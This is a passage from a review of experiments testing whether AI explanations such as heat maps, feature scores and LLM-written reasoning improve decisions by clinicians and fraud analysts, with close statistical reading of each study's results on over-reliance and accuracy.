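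In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found a much closer link between ratings and results. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, all working in Britain, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked first alone, then with an AI's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages.

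The AI compared parts of the new image with parts of its training images. Its explanation showed these matches, with heat maps marking the regions that looked alike. In effect, the explanation was that this fetus was about 30 weeks old because it resembled earlier fetuses of that age.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimates (p = 0.008), and then to 14.3 with explanations added (p = 0.6). The AI alone was off by 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying it.

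The changes behind the small final improvement varied widely between people. Six people improved with explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, two of them by more than 4 days. The average improvement, calculated from the ten published changes, was 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The results are therefore compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or a small harm.

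Nicolson and colleagues found no characteristics, such as age, experience or attitudes to AI, that predicted who benefited. But people who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more (the correlation between rated helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74). With ten people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that liking an explanation goes with a better decision, but the AI's accuracy may partly explain it. The AI was far more accurate than the clinicians, so anything that made them follow it more would usually reduce their errors. One clinician's estimates fell within the AI's suggested range 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% of the time afterwards. This clinician said the explanations had improved their trust, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. For another,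 the share fell from 97% to 69% and the average error rose by 4.4 days. That clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". If the AI had been less accurate than the clinicians, following it more would probably have made the first clinician's estimates worse.

Agreement with the AI doesn't fully account for the improvements, since another clinician also improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with it only 37% of the time. The person whose estimates worsened most, by 4.6 days, described the explanations as "interesting".

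*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a study of doctors prescribing for sepsis, found no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanations were and how far they followed the AI's suggestions. A favourable rating therefore can't be assumed to show that an explanation influenced the decision. This doesn't directly contradict the ultrasound result, because following a suggestion is different from making a more accurate estimate.

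#### Over-reliance when the answer is a number

The ultrasound study also needed a different definition of over-reliance. An estimate of a fetus's age is rarely exactly right, so the researchers could not simply count how often people accepted wrong advice. Nicolson and colleagues instead compared the AI's error with the clinician's own error before seeing the advice:

- Over-reliance is moving towards the AI's estimate when it was less accurate than the clinician's own.
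- Under-reliance is failing to move towards the AI's estimate when it was more accurate.
- Anything else counts as appropriate reliance.

By this measure, clinicians relied on the AI appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was not a significant change.

The definition avoids an arbitrary cut-off for a "correct" estimate, but it can class a good decision as over-reliance. Suppose a fetus is 28 weeks old, a sonographer first estimates 30 weeks, and the AI estimates 25. If she then settles on 28, she is exactly right, but she counts as over-relying on the AI because she moved towards an estimate worse than her own. Researchers who use this definition should therefore also report the change in error, as Nicolson and colleagues did.

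Explanations also raised the clinicians' confidence slightly without increasing their trust in the AI. Their comfort with the idea of using such software at work fell from 4.3 out of 5 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end. Several said the explanations confused them or highlighted areas that a person could not analyse by eye.

### Can a heat map expose a biased model?

A heat map that highlights a patient's shoulder instead of the lungs should warn a doctor not to trust an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, using models they had deliberately biased. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

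The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Everyone first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it, three using a standard model and three using a biased one. Half the clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, and the other half also saw heat maps.

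Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | AI-only support | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps might have prevented anywhere from none of the loss to more than half of it. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model are also uncertain, since each of the two figures has a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

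Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models had focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this in the heat maps. For a patient over 80, for example, a map might highlight areas of low bone density.

To benefit from such a map, a clinician must notice that the coloured area is over bone, decide that this isn't just the usual imprecision of heat maps, and conclude that the prediction is worthless. She might also work out that the model is using thin bones as a sign of age, but the map shows only which areas the model relied on, not what it inferred from them. In the University of Michigan's account, Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

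These results are compatible with Kayser and colleagues' finding that people did better with heat maps than with text when the AI's advice was wrong. That experiment compared heat maps with text, which encouraged people to agree with the AI, while Jabbour and colleagues compared them with no explanation. Kayser and colleagues also asked participants after every film whether the explanation had helped them judge if the AI was right, partly to make them engage with it. Doctors using ordinary hospital software would not be asked this.

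The trial casts serious doubt on the idea that showing doctors how a model works will protect patients from its faults. A heat map can accurately show what the model relied on and still fail to change the clinician's decision. Clinicians might do better after training in reading heat maps, but this trial didn't test that.

### Feature scores and the problem with measuring acceptance

Feature scores pose a similar difficulty, because clinicians have to interpret them before using them in a decision. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases, saw the AI's advice, and decided again. The advice was either the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, or a version with a clinical explanation. Each form covered six cases, and the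 researchers varied the order in which clinicians saw them.

Clinicians accepted the AI's advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP scores. Those who accepted more of it also tended to report more trust and satisfaction, and better usability.

This is good evidence that the clinical explanation was more persuasive, but not that it led to better decisions, because a persuasive explanation raises acceptance whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI recommends two units of blood for a patient who needs none, a doctor who moves from zero to two has fully accepted the advice. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, written explanations also increased agreement with the AI, and they did harm when it was wrong.

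The correlations with trust and satisfaction have the same limitation. They show that what clinicians said about the system was consistent with how far they followed its advice, but not whether they were right to follow it. Testing that would require a standard for the correct blood order and some cases in which the AI's advice was wrong.

### Reporting right and wrong advice separately

An experiment on brain tumours shows what researchers can learn by separating right AI advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada to grade tumours called gliomas from MRI scans. Each scan showed either a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a less aggressive tumour. The participants answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a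 final time after seeing a heat map. The researchers had tested 16 ways of producing the heat map and picked the one that best reflected how the model worked.

The surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not (p = 0.35). The AI alone scored 88.0%.

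The table uses the published counts to split these results by whether the AI was right. It pools all 759 sets of three answers, so its totals differ slightly from the averages above.

| | Surgeon alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 right (86.0%) | 612 right (91.3%) | 616 right (91.9%) |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 right (56.2%) | 42 right (47.2%) | 43 right (48.3%) |
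| All | 626 right (82.5%) | 654 right (86.2%) | 659 right (86.8%) |

The AI's prediction led surgeons to correct 36 wrong answers but also to abandon 8 right ones. This harm appears in the upper rows but not in the bottom one. The heat map then led to 9 corrections and 4 new mistakes. The middle row improved by only one decision, and it would have improved noticeably if the heat map had helped surgeons recognise the AI's errors.

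With these two rows, a hospital can estimate what would happen with a less accurate AI. The prediction raised accuracy by 5.4 points when it was right and lowered it by 9.0 points when it was wrong. If *w* is the share of predictions that are wrong, the gains and losses cancel out when:

5.4 × (1 − *w*) = 9.0 × *w*

This gives a *w* of about 0.37. If surgeons responded in the same way, an AI that was wrong on more than 37% of scans would lower their accuracy. They might not, though, since they would probably come to trust such an AI less.

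#### The baseline must be split too

Surgeons who saw the AI's prediction were 91.3% accurate when it was right and 47.2% accurate when it was wrong. Part of this 44-point gap came from the difficulty of the scans rather than from bad advice, because scans that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Surgeons working alone were 30 points less accurate on the scans that the AI got wrong.

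Researchers therefore need to compare an explanation with AI-only support within each row, using the same cases. Here the difference is +0.6 points when the AI was right and +1.1 points when it was wrong, both tiny.

Some studies test only correct AI advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges doing so, and Gaube and colleagues did the same in their experiment with arrows on X-rays.

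#### False alarms and missed illnesses

An AI's advice can also be wrong in two ways. It may report an illness that the patient doesn't have or miss one that the patient does have, and the harms can be very different. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models did damage mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose illnesses that weren't there, which lowered their specificity (how often they correctly say that a patient does not have an illness).

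In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the AI always suggested that a finding was present, so its only errors were false alarms. The experiment therefore didn't test how heat maps or short texts affect doctors when the AI misses a finding. A heat map for a missed pneumonia might have no red patch over the affected lung, and a doctor may be less likely to notice a missing patch than a misplaced one.

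A full report would therefore give accuracy for each type of error and the number of different cases behind each figure. In the glioma study, the AI was wrong on only 3 of the 25 scans, and all 89 decisions involving wrong advice came from those three. If surgeons' answers to the same scan had a correlation of 0.3, the 89 decisions would provide about as much information about accuracy on wrong advice as nine independent ones. Comparing each surgeon's answers before and after the heat map uses the data better, but the result still describes only three scans.

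One of the three scans that the AI supposedly got wrong is also doubtful, because Jin and colleagues question its recorded diagnosis. Surgeons gave its heat map an average of 6.65 out of 10 for how well it matched their own judgement, compared with 6.12 for all the maps. If the AI was right about that scan, the heat map was convincing rather than misleading, and a third of the evidence on wrong advice belongs in the row for correct advice.

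### What staged cases and small samples limit

Researchers run these experiments on old or invented cases because they need to know the right answer and can't give doctors deliberately wrong advice about patients in their care. But deciding on such a case differs in several ways from deciding about a current patient.

Clinicians in these experiments often had less information than they would at work. The sonographers estimated a fetus's age by eye, although they would normally measure its head and consult a growth chart, so none of them was an expert in the task. The neurosurgeons graded tumours from scans, whereas they would normally also consider the patient's characteristics and symptoms. With less information, they may have relied more on the AI than they would in a hospital.

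The AI in these experiments also makes more errors than good software should. The AI was wrong on 30% of the films in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, and half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' trial used a biased model. Frequent mistakes may make participants more cautious, so over-reliance could be worse in practice, where a doctor might see dozens of correct predictions before a wrong one. But a doctor responsible for a real patient may check more carefully than someone completing an online survey.

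The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment that used deliberately extreme unsafe advice. The researchers expected this to give a low estimate of how often doctors follow dangerous suggestions, since borderline suggestions are harder to recognise as unsafe. They also showed identical explanations with safe and unsafe advice for the same patient, so the explanations could not have helped doctors distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice.

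The order of the stages is also a problem. The sonographers always saw explanations last, after doing the task twice, so practice could account for some of their improvement. The neurosurgeons saw the heat map seconds after committing to an answer, and changed only 13 of 759 answers. People who saw the prediction and the heat map together might have been influenced more. Kayser and colleagues avoided both problems by giving each participant different films in each condition and randomising the order.

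A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence of no effect. A study of ten clinicians whose results varied as much as the sonographers' did would have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 4 days, and would probably miss a much smaller one. Jin and colleagues calculated from a pilot that they needed 13 surgeons to detect the effect of adding the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map to the prediction probably has a much smaller effect, which would take a larger study to detect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* lists the glioma experiment as one of only eight studies with a low risk of bias, so most studies are weaker.

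A study testing whether explanations protect against an AI's mistakes should include many different mistakes, even if each doctor sees only a few. Recruiting more doctors would not be enough. Kayser and colleagues had 85 participants, but only 24 of their 80 films came with wrong advice, and they had to divide those 24 between the revealing and misleading combinations.

None of these experiments followed clinicians for long. Kayser and colleagues' experiment lasted an hour. The sonographers had never used heat maps before and saw explanations in only one of the three stages of their experiment. After several months, clinicians might learn to recognise when a heat map indicates a problem, or they might stop looking at it.

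## Trials of explanations written by large language models

The written explanations in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment were about one sentence long. A large language model can explain its reasoning over several paragraphs, which gives a doctor more to check but can also make the explanation more persuasive. Two randomised trials published in 2026 tested such explanations on doctors. In one, radiologists made better diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with a shorter answer. In the other, primary care physicians gained less from an AI's diagnosis of a skin condition when it came with written reasons, although that difference could be due to chance.

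### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short patient history and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type their own diagnoses.

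The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or to see one of three kinds of text from GPT-4 with every case. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. A second kind listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third went step by step through the history and the images to a single diagnosis.

| Support | Radiologists | Average length | AI's diagnosis right | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
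|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Standard output | 24 | 63 words | 15 of 20 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 209 words | 13 of 20 (16 anywhere in the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step | 23 | 189 words | 16 of 20 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the standard output by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040). This comparison matters most here because it comes closest to isolating what the explanation adds. It isn't a pure comparison with AI-only support, because the standard output averaged 63 words and the published example mentions the scan findings and the patient's history before it reaches a diagnosis. The 7.2 points are therefore the difference between a long explanation and a short or missing one.

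The result is also fragile. Each group had different radiologists, so a few unusually good ones in a group of 23 could noticeably shift its average. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 didn't finish. If those who disliked long texts were more likely to give up, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

Radiologists in the three AI groups rated the AI about equally useful, so no one could have told from their ratings which format went with the best diagnoses. However, each radiologist saw only one format and so could not compare it with the others.

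### Better explanations or better advice?

The three prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. Asking it to reason step by step produced one more correct diagnosis than the standard prompt did. With only 20 cases, the difference could easily be luck, but it still gave every radiologist in the step-by-step group an advantage.

Radiologists who received correct advice from the AI gave the right diagnosis about nine times in ten. Spitzer and colleagues report that the AI alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, which implies that radiologists were right less than a third of the time after wrong advice. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 from the model therefore added an estimated 3 to 4.5 points to the radiologists' accuracy, or about half of the 7.2-point lead. A hospital could get that part of the benefit by having the model reason step by step and showing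 radiologists only its diagnosis.

The best evidence that the step-by-step format itself helped comes from a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists' odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard output (p = 0.016), which would raise a radiologist's accuracy from 70% to 79%.

Their other check used only cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard output, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. The published percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases, and accuracy this high is possible only if the AI was right on nearly all of them. The check therefore has little power, and it can't test whether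 reasoning helps radiologists notice a wrong diagnosis.

After adjustment for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, the paper gives the lead of step-by-step reasoning over the standard output as 7.0 points (−0.9 to 14.9, p = 0.081), which is no longer significant. But it prints the same figures for a comparison with the group that had no AI, so one of these must be a mistake. The figures probably describe the standard output's lead over no AI. If so, the adjusted lead of step-by-step reasoning over the standard output would be 15.1 − 7.0 = 8.1 points, with an unknown margin of error.

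When the researchers adjusted for decision time and the lengths of the AI's text and the radiologists' answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. That doesn't prove that length accounted for the difference. Everyone in a group read the same 20 texts, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of a format from that of its length. Decision time is also partly a result of the explanation. If reading the reasoning made radiologists think longer and answer better, adjusting for time would remove some of the benefit the trial was meant to measure.

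### Did the reasoning help radiologists catch mistakes?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could see where the AI had gone wrong. To test this, they recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI. The ranges in the table show how this rate of agreement differed between correct and incorrect explanations.

| Support | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
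|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The figures support the conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard output, but they followed correct advice more often, about 92% of the time compared with 89% with all cases pooled.

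The step-by-step group did better because it received slightly more correct advice and accepted slightly more of it. There is no sign that it was better at catching errors. Correct answers that followed correct advice made up about 74% of all answers in the step-by-step group (advice was correct in 16 of 20 cases and followed in 92% of those) and 67% in the standard group (correct in 15 of 20 and followed in 89%). This gap accounts for the full 7.2-point difference between the groups.

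Radiologists followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step reasoning contained an error and 90.8% when it didn't. This suggests that they weren't checking the reasoning, since errors in it should have made them doubt the diagnosis. Every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step group also came with a faulty explanation, which made wrong diagnoses easier to catch. The group therefore never saw accurate details supporting a wrong diagnosis, the combination that misled doctors in Kayser and colleagues' experiment.

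The list did do harm when its first diagnosis was wrong. In three of those seven cases the correct diagnosis was listed second, but most radiologists still chose the first, perhaps because the ranking persuaded them. The researchers suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses because five named options look complete. This may also be true, but it doesn't explain why the radiologists passed over a correct diagnosis that was listed.

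### The same explanations for lay people and physicians

The dermatologists' agreement scores above come from a study by Xu and colleagues, who first released their results in December 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In another, 153 primary care physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of a range of skin conditions. Each participant judged 12 images. The AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12 images each lay person saw, and on an average of 9.5 of the 12 each physician saw.

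Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with a heat map, three similar images or a written explanation. Half of them answered first without the AI's help and then again with it. The other half saw the AI's advice before giving any answer.

An image classifier made every diagnosis. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, then received the photograph and the diagnosis and gave reasons for the diagnosis in a few short bullet points. Its instructions for the physicians' version included "Only list criteria that you are certain of." Nobody asked it whether the diagnosis was right. Because GPT-4V worked from the photograph and the diagnosis, its explanations could not have been faithful to the classifier's own computation. But this design has a great advantage over that of the radiology trial, because the diagnosis stayed the same whichever explanation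 came with it.

The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when participants who had first answered alone saw the AI's advice.

| | Prediction alone | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people, advice right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| Lay people, advice wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| Lay people, all images | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |
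| Physicians, all images | +25.8 | +21.6 | +21.0 | +17.7 |

Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference is significant by itself, but together they widen the gap between right and wrong advice by 11.3 points, which is significant (p = 0.032). The explanations did better than the prediction alone overall because the AI was right on five out of six images. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time.

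In one example, an accurate description could have misled readers. The AI mistook an unusual but non-cancerous mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." The mole was asymmetrical, and asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma. A lay person who checked the statement against the photograph would have found it true and had more reason to believe the wrong diagnosis.

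### How well did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, whatever explanation they saw. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the trial from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall against AI errors. On this view, a physician checks an explanation against what she already knows, while a lay person may have little besides the explanation to rely on.

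That may well be true, but this trial is weak evidence for it. The physicians' first diagnosis, made before they saw the AI's advice, was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall far. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have been misled, but her accuracy would still be zero. Lay people chose between only two options and were right 70% of the time, so their accuracy could fall much further. A better measure would be how often the physicians' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, which Spitzer and colleagues recorded for radiologists.

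Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and compared how many in each group were "deferential", meaning that they got an image right only if the AI had. After adjustment for other characteristics, this pattern was 6.7 percentage points less common among physicians (p = 0.037). But people can also fit this definition because they lack knowledge. The physicians saw an average of 2.5 images with wrong advice. If they had ignored the AI and been right 11.5% of the time, about 74% would have got all of those images wrong and could have counted as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would count as deferential even more often, without trusting the AI any more than the physicians did.

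The physicians' more obvious problem was that they relied on the AI too little. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, whereas copying the AI's diagnosis would have been right about 79% of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60% of cases, which suggests that many of them added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first.

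#### Less accurate, but better at knowing when they were right

The physicians' gain was 8.1 points smaller with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the 95% interval runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. Only about 19 physicians in each format answered alone first. In the MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe says that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". That is true of the averages, but the difference was not significant, as Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out.

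Written explanations may also have helped the physicians judge when their diagnoses were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). This could matter even if the diagnoses are no more accurate, because a doctor whose confidence is a good guide to her accuracy knows better when to refer a patient or order a biopsy. For lay people, however, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

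The trial also tested whether liking the explanations predicted a larger gain in accuracy. Physicians rated four statements about the explanations, including that they "help me to make the final decision". Higher ratings did not predict a significantly larger gain (p = 0.20). The analysis could have missed a modest link because it also adjusted for the physicians' trust in the AI, which probably rises and falls with these ratings.

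### Seeing the AI's answer first

Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement were noticeably more likely to defer to it. It cites the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying the effect was particularly strong with written explanations. The preprint's statistics are less conclusive.

Among physicians who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. Adjusting for the physicians' characteristics reduced the difference to 12 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Among lay people, the difference averaged 8.4 points across the formats and was not significant for any single format. Final accuracy differed little between the two orders, by no more than half a point for lay people and 2 points for physicians, although the interval for physicians runs from 9 points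 in one direction to 5 in the other.

Those findings can all be true. Early advice probably has more influence, so it would help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2015 trial with simulated patients in which early suggestions made general practitioners more accurate, while suggestions that came after they had formed a first idea made little difference. Similarly, the neurosurgeons in the glioma experiment saw a heat map after committing to an answer and changed very few of their diagnoses.

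Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This preserves an independent opinion and probably reduces over-reliance. It could also increase under-reliance, which was the larger problem among the physicians in their study, and it takes extra time with every patient.

### Can both results be right?

The trials may disagree less than they seem to. A true benefit of 0.3 to 4.4 points from written explanations would fit both trials' intervals. If about half of the radiologists' 7.2-point lead came from better advice, the remaining 3.6 points or so would fall within that range. Still, the trials differed in several ways that might have produced a real difference in benefit.

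**Expertise in the task.** The radiologists were working in their own field, unlike the primary care physicians, who were not dermatologists. Reasons may be useful only to someone who knows enough to check them. If so, the radiologists should have rejected more wrong advice when they saw the reasoning, but they didn't. This theory also fits poorly with Gaube and colleagues' experiment, in which arrows on X-rays seemed to help non-radiologists at least as much as radiologists.

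Without AI, the radiologists were right about 65% of the time, judging from the published figures, and the physicians 11.5% of the time. A few supporting reasons may be enough to convince a doctor who is already considering the correct diagnosis, but a short list of features may not convince one who has never considered it. This fits the finding that the radiologists mainly became more willing to accept correct advice, but neither trial tested it directly.

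The physicians in the skin trial typed their diagnoses, while the lay people chose between two options. This helps to explain why their results differed. The answer format can't explain why the two groups of doctors differed, because both typed their answers.

The radiologists read nearly 190 words of GPT-4's reasoning about its own diagnosis, while the physicians saw a few bullet points supporting another model's diagnosis. Longer reasoning might be more useful, or merely more persuasive.

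The radiologists answered only once, with the AI's text in front of them. The physicians' gains come from those who had already answered alone, and people who have committed to an answer may pay less attention to an explanation.

The advice stayed the same in the skin trial but not in the radiology trial. This is the only one of these differences whose effect can be estimated from the published figures, and the effect is large enough to matter.

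Researchers could separate most of these possibilities in one trial. They would have a model reason through each case once, then randomly assign doctors to see the diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with the reasoning, or the diagnosis with an equally long text that only restates the case. The diagnosis for each case would be the same in all three groups. If doctors did better with the reasoning than with the restatement, the content of the reasoning must have helped. If they did equally well with both, length or apparent thoroughness would be the more likely cause of any benefit over the diagnosis alone.

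Both trials also used GPT-4 models from early 2024. Newer models make fewer diagnostic errors, but they may give more convincing reasons when they are wrong. The balance between gains and losses could therefore have changed in either direction.

### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

In both trials, doctors would have done better on average by copying the AI, and this may become common. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system of several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

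Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as those from the journal, and that none took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that a hospital study is planned. So the results don't show that the system would outperform a hospital's doctors in practice, but they make it important to ask what purpose an explanation would serve if it did.

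The usual answer is that an explanation lets the doctor overrule the AI when it is wrong. But overruling a wrong diagnosis helps only if the doctor replaces it with the right one, and doctors will also overrule some diagnoses that were right. As shares of all cases:

final accuracy = AI's accuracy − right advice rejected + wrong advice replaced with the right diagnosis

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave 460 answers. The published percentages imply that they rejected right advice 28 times and wrong advice 64 times. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed to find the right diagnosis in at least 28 of those 64 cases. They were quite good at noticing wrong advice but not at working out the right diagnosis, which they must have found in fewer than 28 of those cases because the AI alone was more accurate than they were.

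The same behaviour would do more harm with a better AI. Suppose the AI were right in 95 cases out of 100, and the radiologists still rejected about 8% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. They would reject seven or eight correct diagnoses and three or four wrong ones. Even if they replaced all the wrong ones with the right diagnosis, they would be less accurate than the AI. Doctors might reject such an AI's advice less often, but an explanation that encouraged them to question it more could easily lower their accuracy.

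Whether a more persuasive explanation helps doctors depends on the AI's accuracy. With an accurate AI, it would improve decisions, as may have happened in the fetal-age experiment. But if the AI's performance fell on a new scanner or in a new group of patients, the same explanation would persuade doctors to accept its mistakes. Xu and colleagues also found that the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle but struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in an image, so an AI that is better on average may still be worse on a recognisable kind of case.

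Explanations might be more useful for showing doctors what information the AI used. A doctor who can't match the AI's diagnostic skill may still know facts about the patient that the AI lacks. If an explanation of a pneumonia diagnosis states that the patient has no history of heart disease, but the doctor knows he had a heart attack last year, she has a good reason to question the diagnosis without having to judge the rest of the reasoning.

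Explanations could also help doctors decide when to look for more evidence. In both trials, a doctor who rejected the AI's diagnosis had to supply another one, and a wrong one counted as a failure. In a clinic, she could instead order a biopsy or ask a specialist. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer. To test whether explanations help with this, researchers would have to let doctors ask for another test or opinion, then count how many of the AI's errors this caught and how many patients had a test they didn't need.

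## Trials on real cases and interviews with experts

Two experiments tested AI explanations on the same three professional fraud analysts, but the researchers came to different conclusions. Only the second experiment let the analysts pass a purchase they were unsure about to a senior colleague, as fraud analysts can in practice. It also used a different mix of purchases and a different measure of success.

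### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Both experiments used an online retailer's own fraud model, which gives every purchase a risk score. The retailer's system automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts review most of those in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts approve or decline 1,300 past purchases from this middle band. For 200 purchases, the analysts saw only the details, such as the billing address and payment history. For another 200, they also saw the risk score. For the other 900, they saw the details, the score and an explanation that listed six factors, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green.

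SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, three feature attribution methods, each produced 300 explanations. LIME fits a simple model to the AI's outputs for slightly altered versions of a case. TreeInterpreter follows a case through the model's decision trees and adds up how much each step changed the score.

The analysts were less accurate with the score than without it, and the explanations seemed to restore at least half of the lost accuracy. But Jesus and colleagues had selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, and they counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* that neither choice reflects the analysts' real work. They ran a new experiment with 500 purchases in each condition, kept the real fraud rate of 15%, and let the analysts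 escalate purchases to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing factors picked at random and the other listing factors that could not matter, such as the number of cents in the price.

Their main measure was the share of revenue lost through wrong decisions:

percent dollar regret = revenue lost to wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were right

They assumed that a legitimate customer's future purchases would be worth three times the current one, so a $100 sale counts as $400. Wrongly blocking it carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, an expected loss of $50 + $30 = $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counts as a $300 loss, partly because lax checks attract more fraud. An escalated purchase counts as a correct decision but adds ten minutes.

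| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
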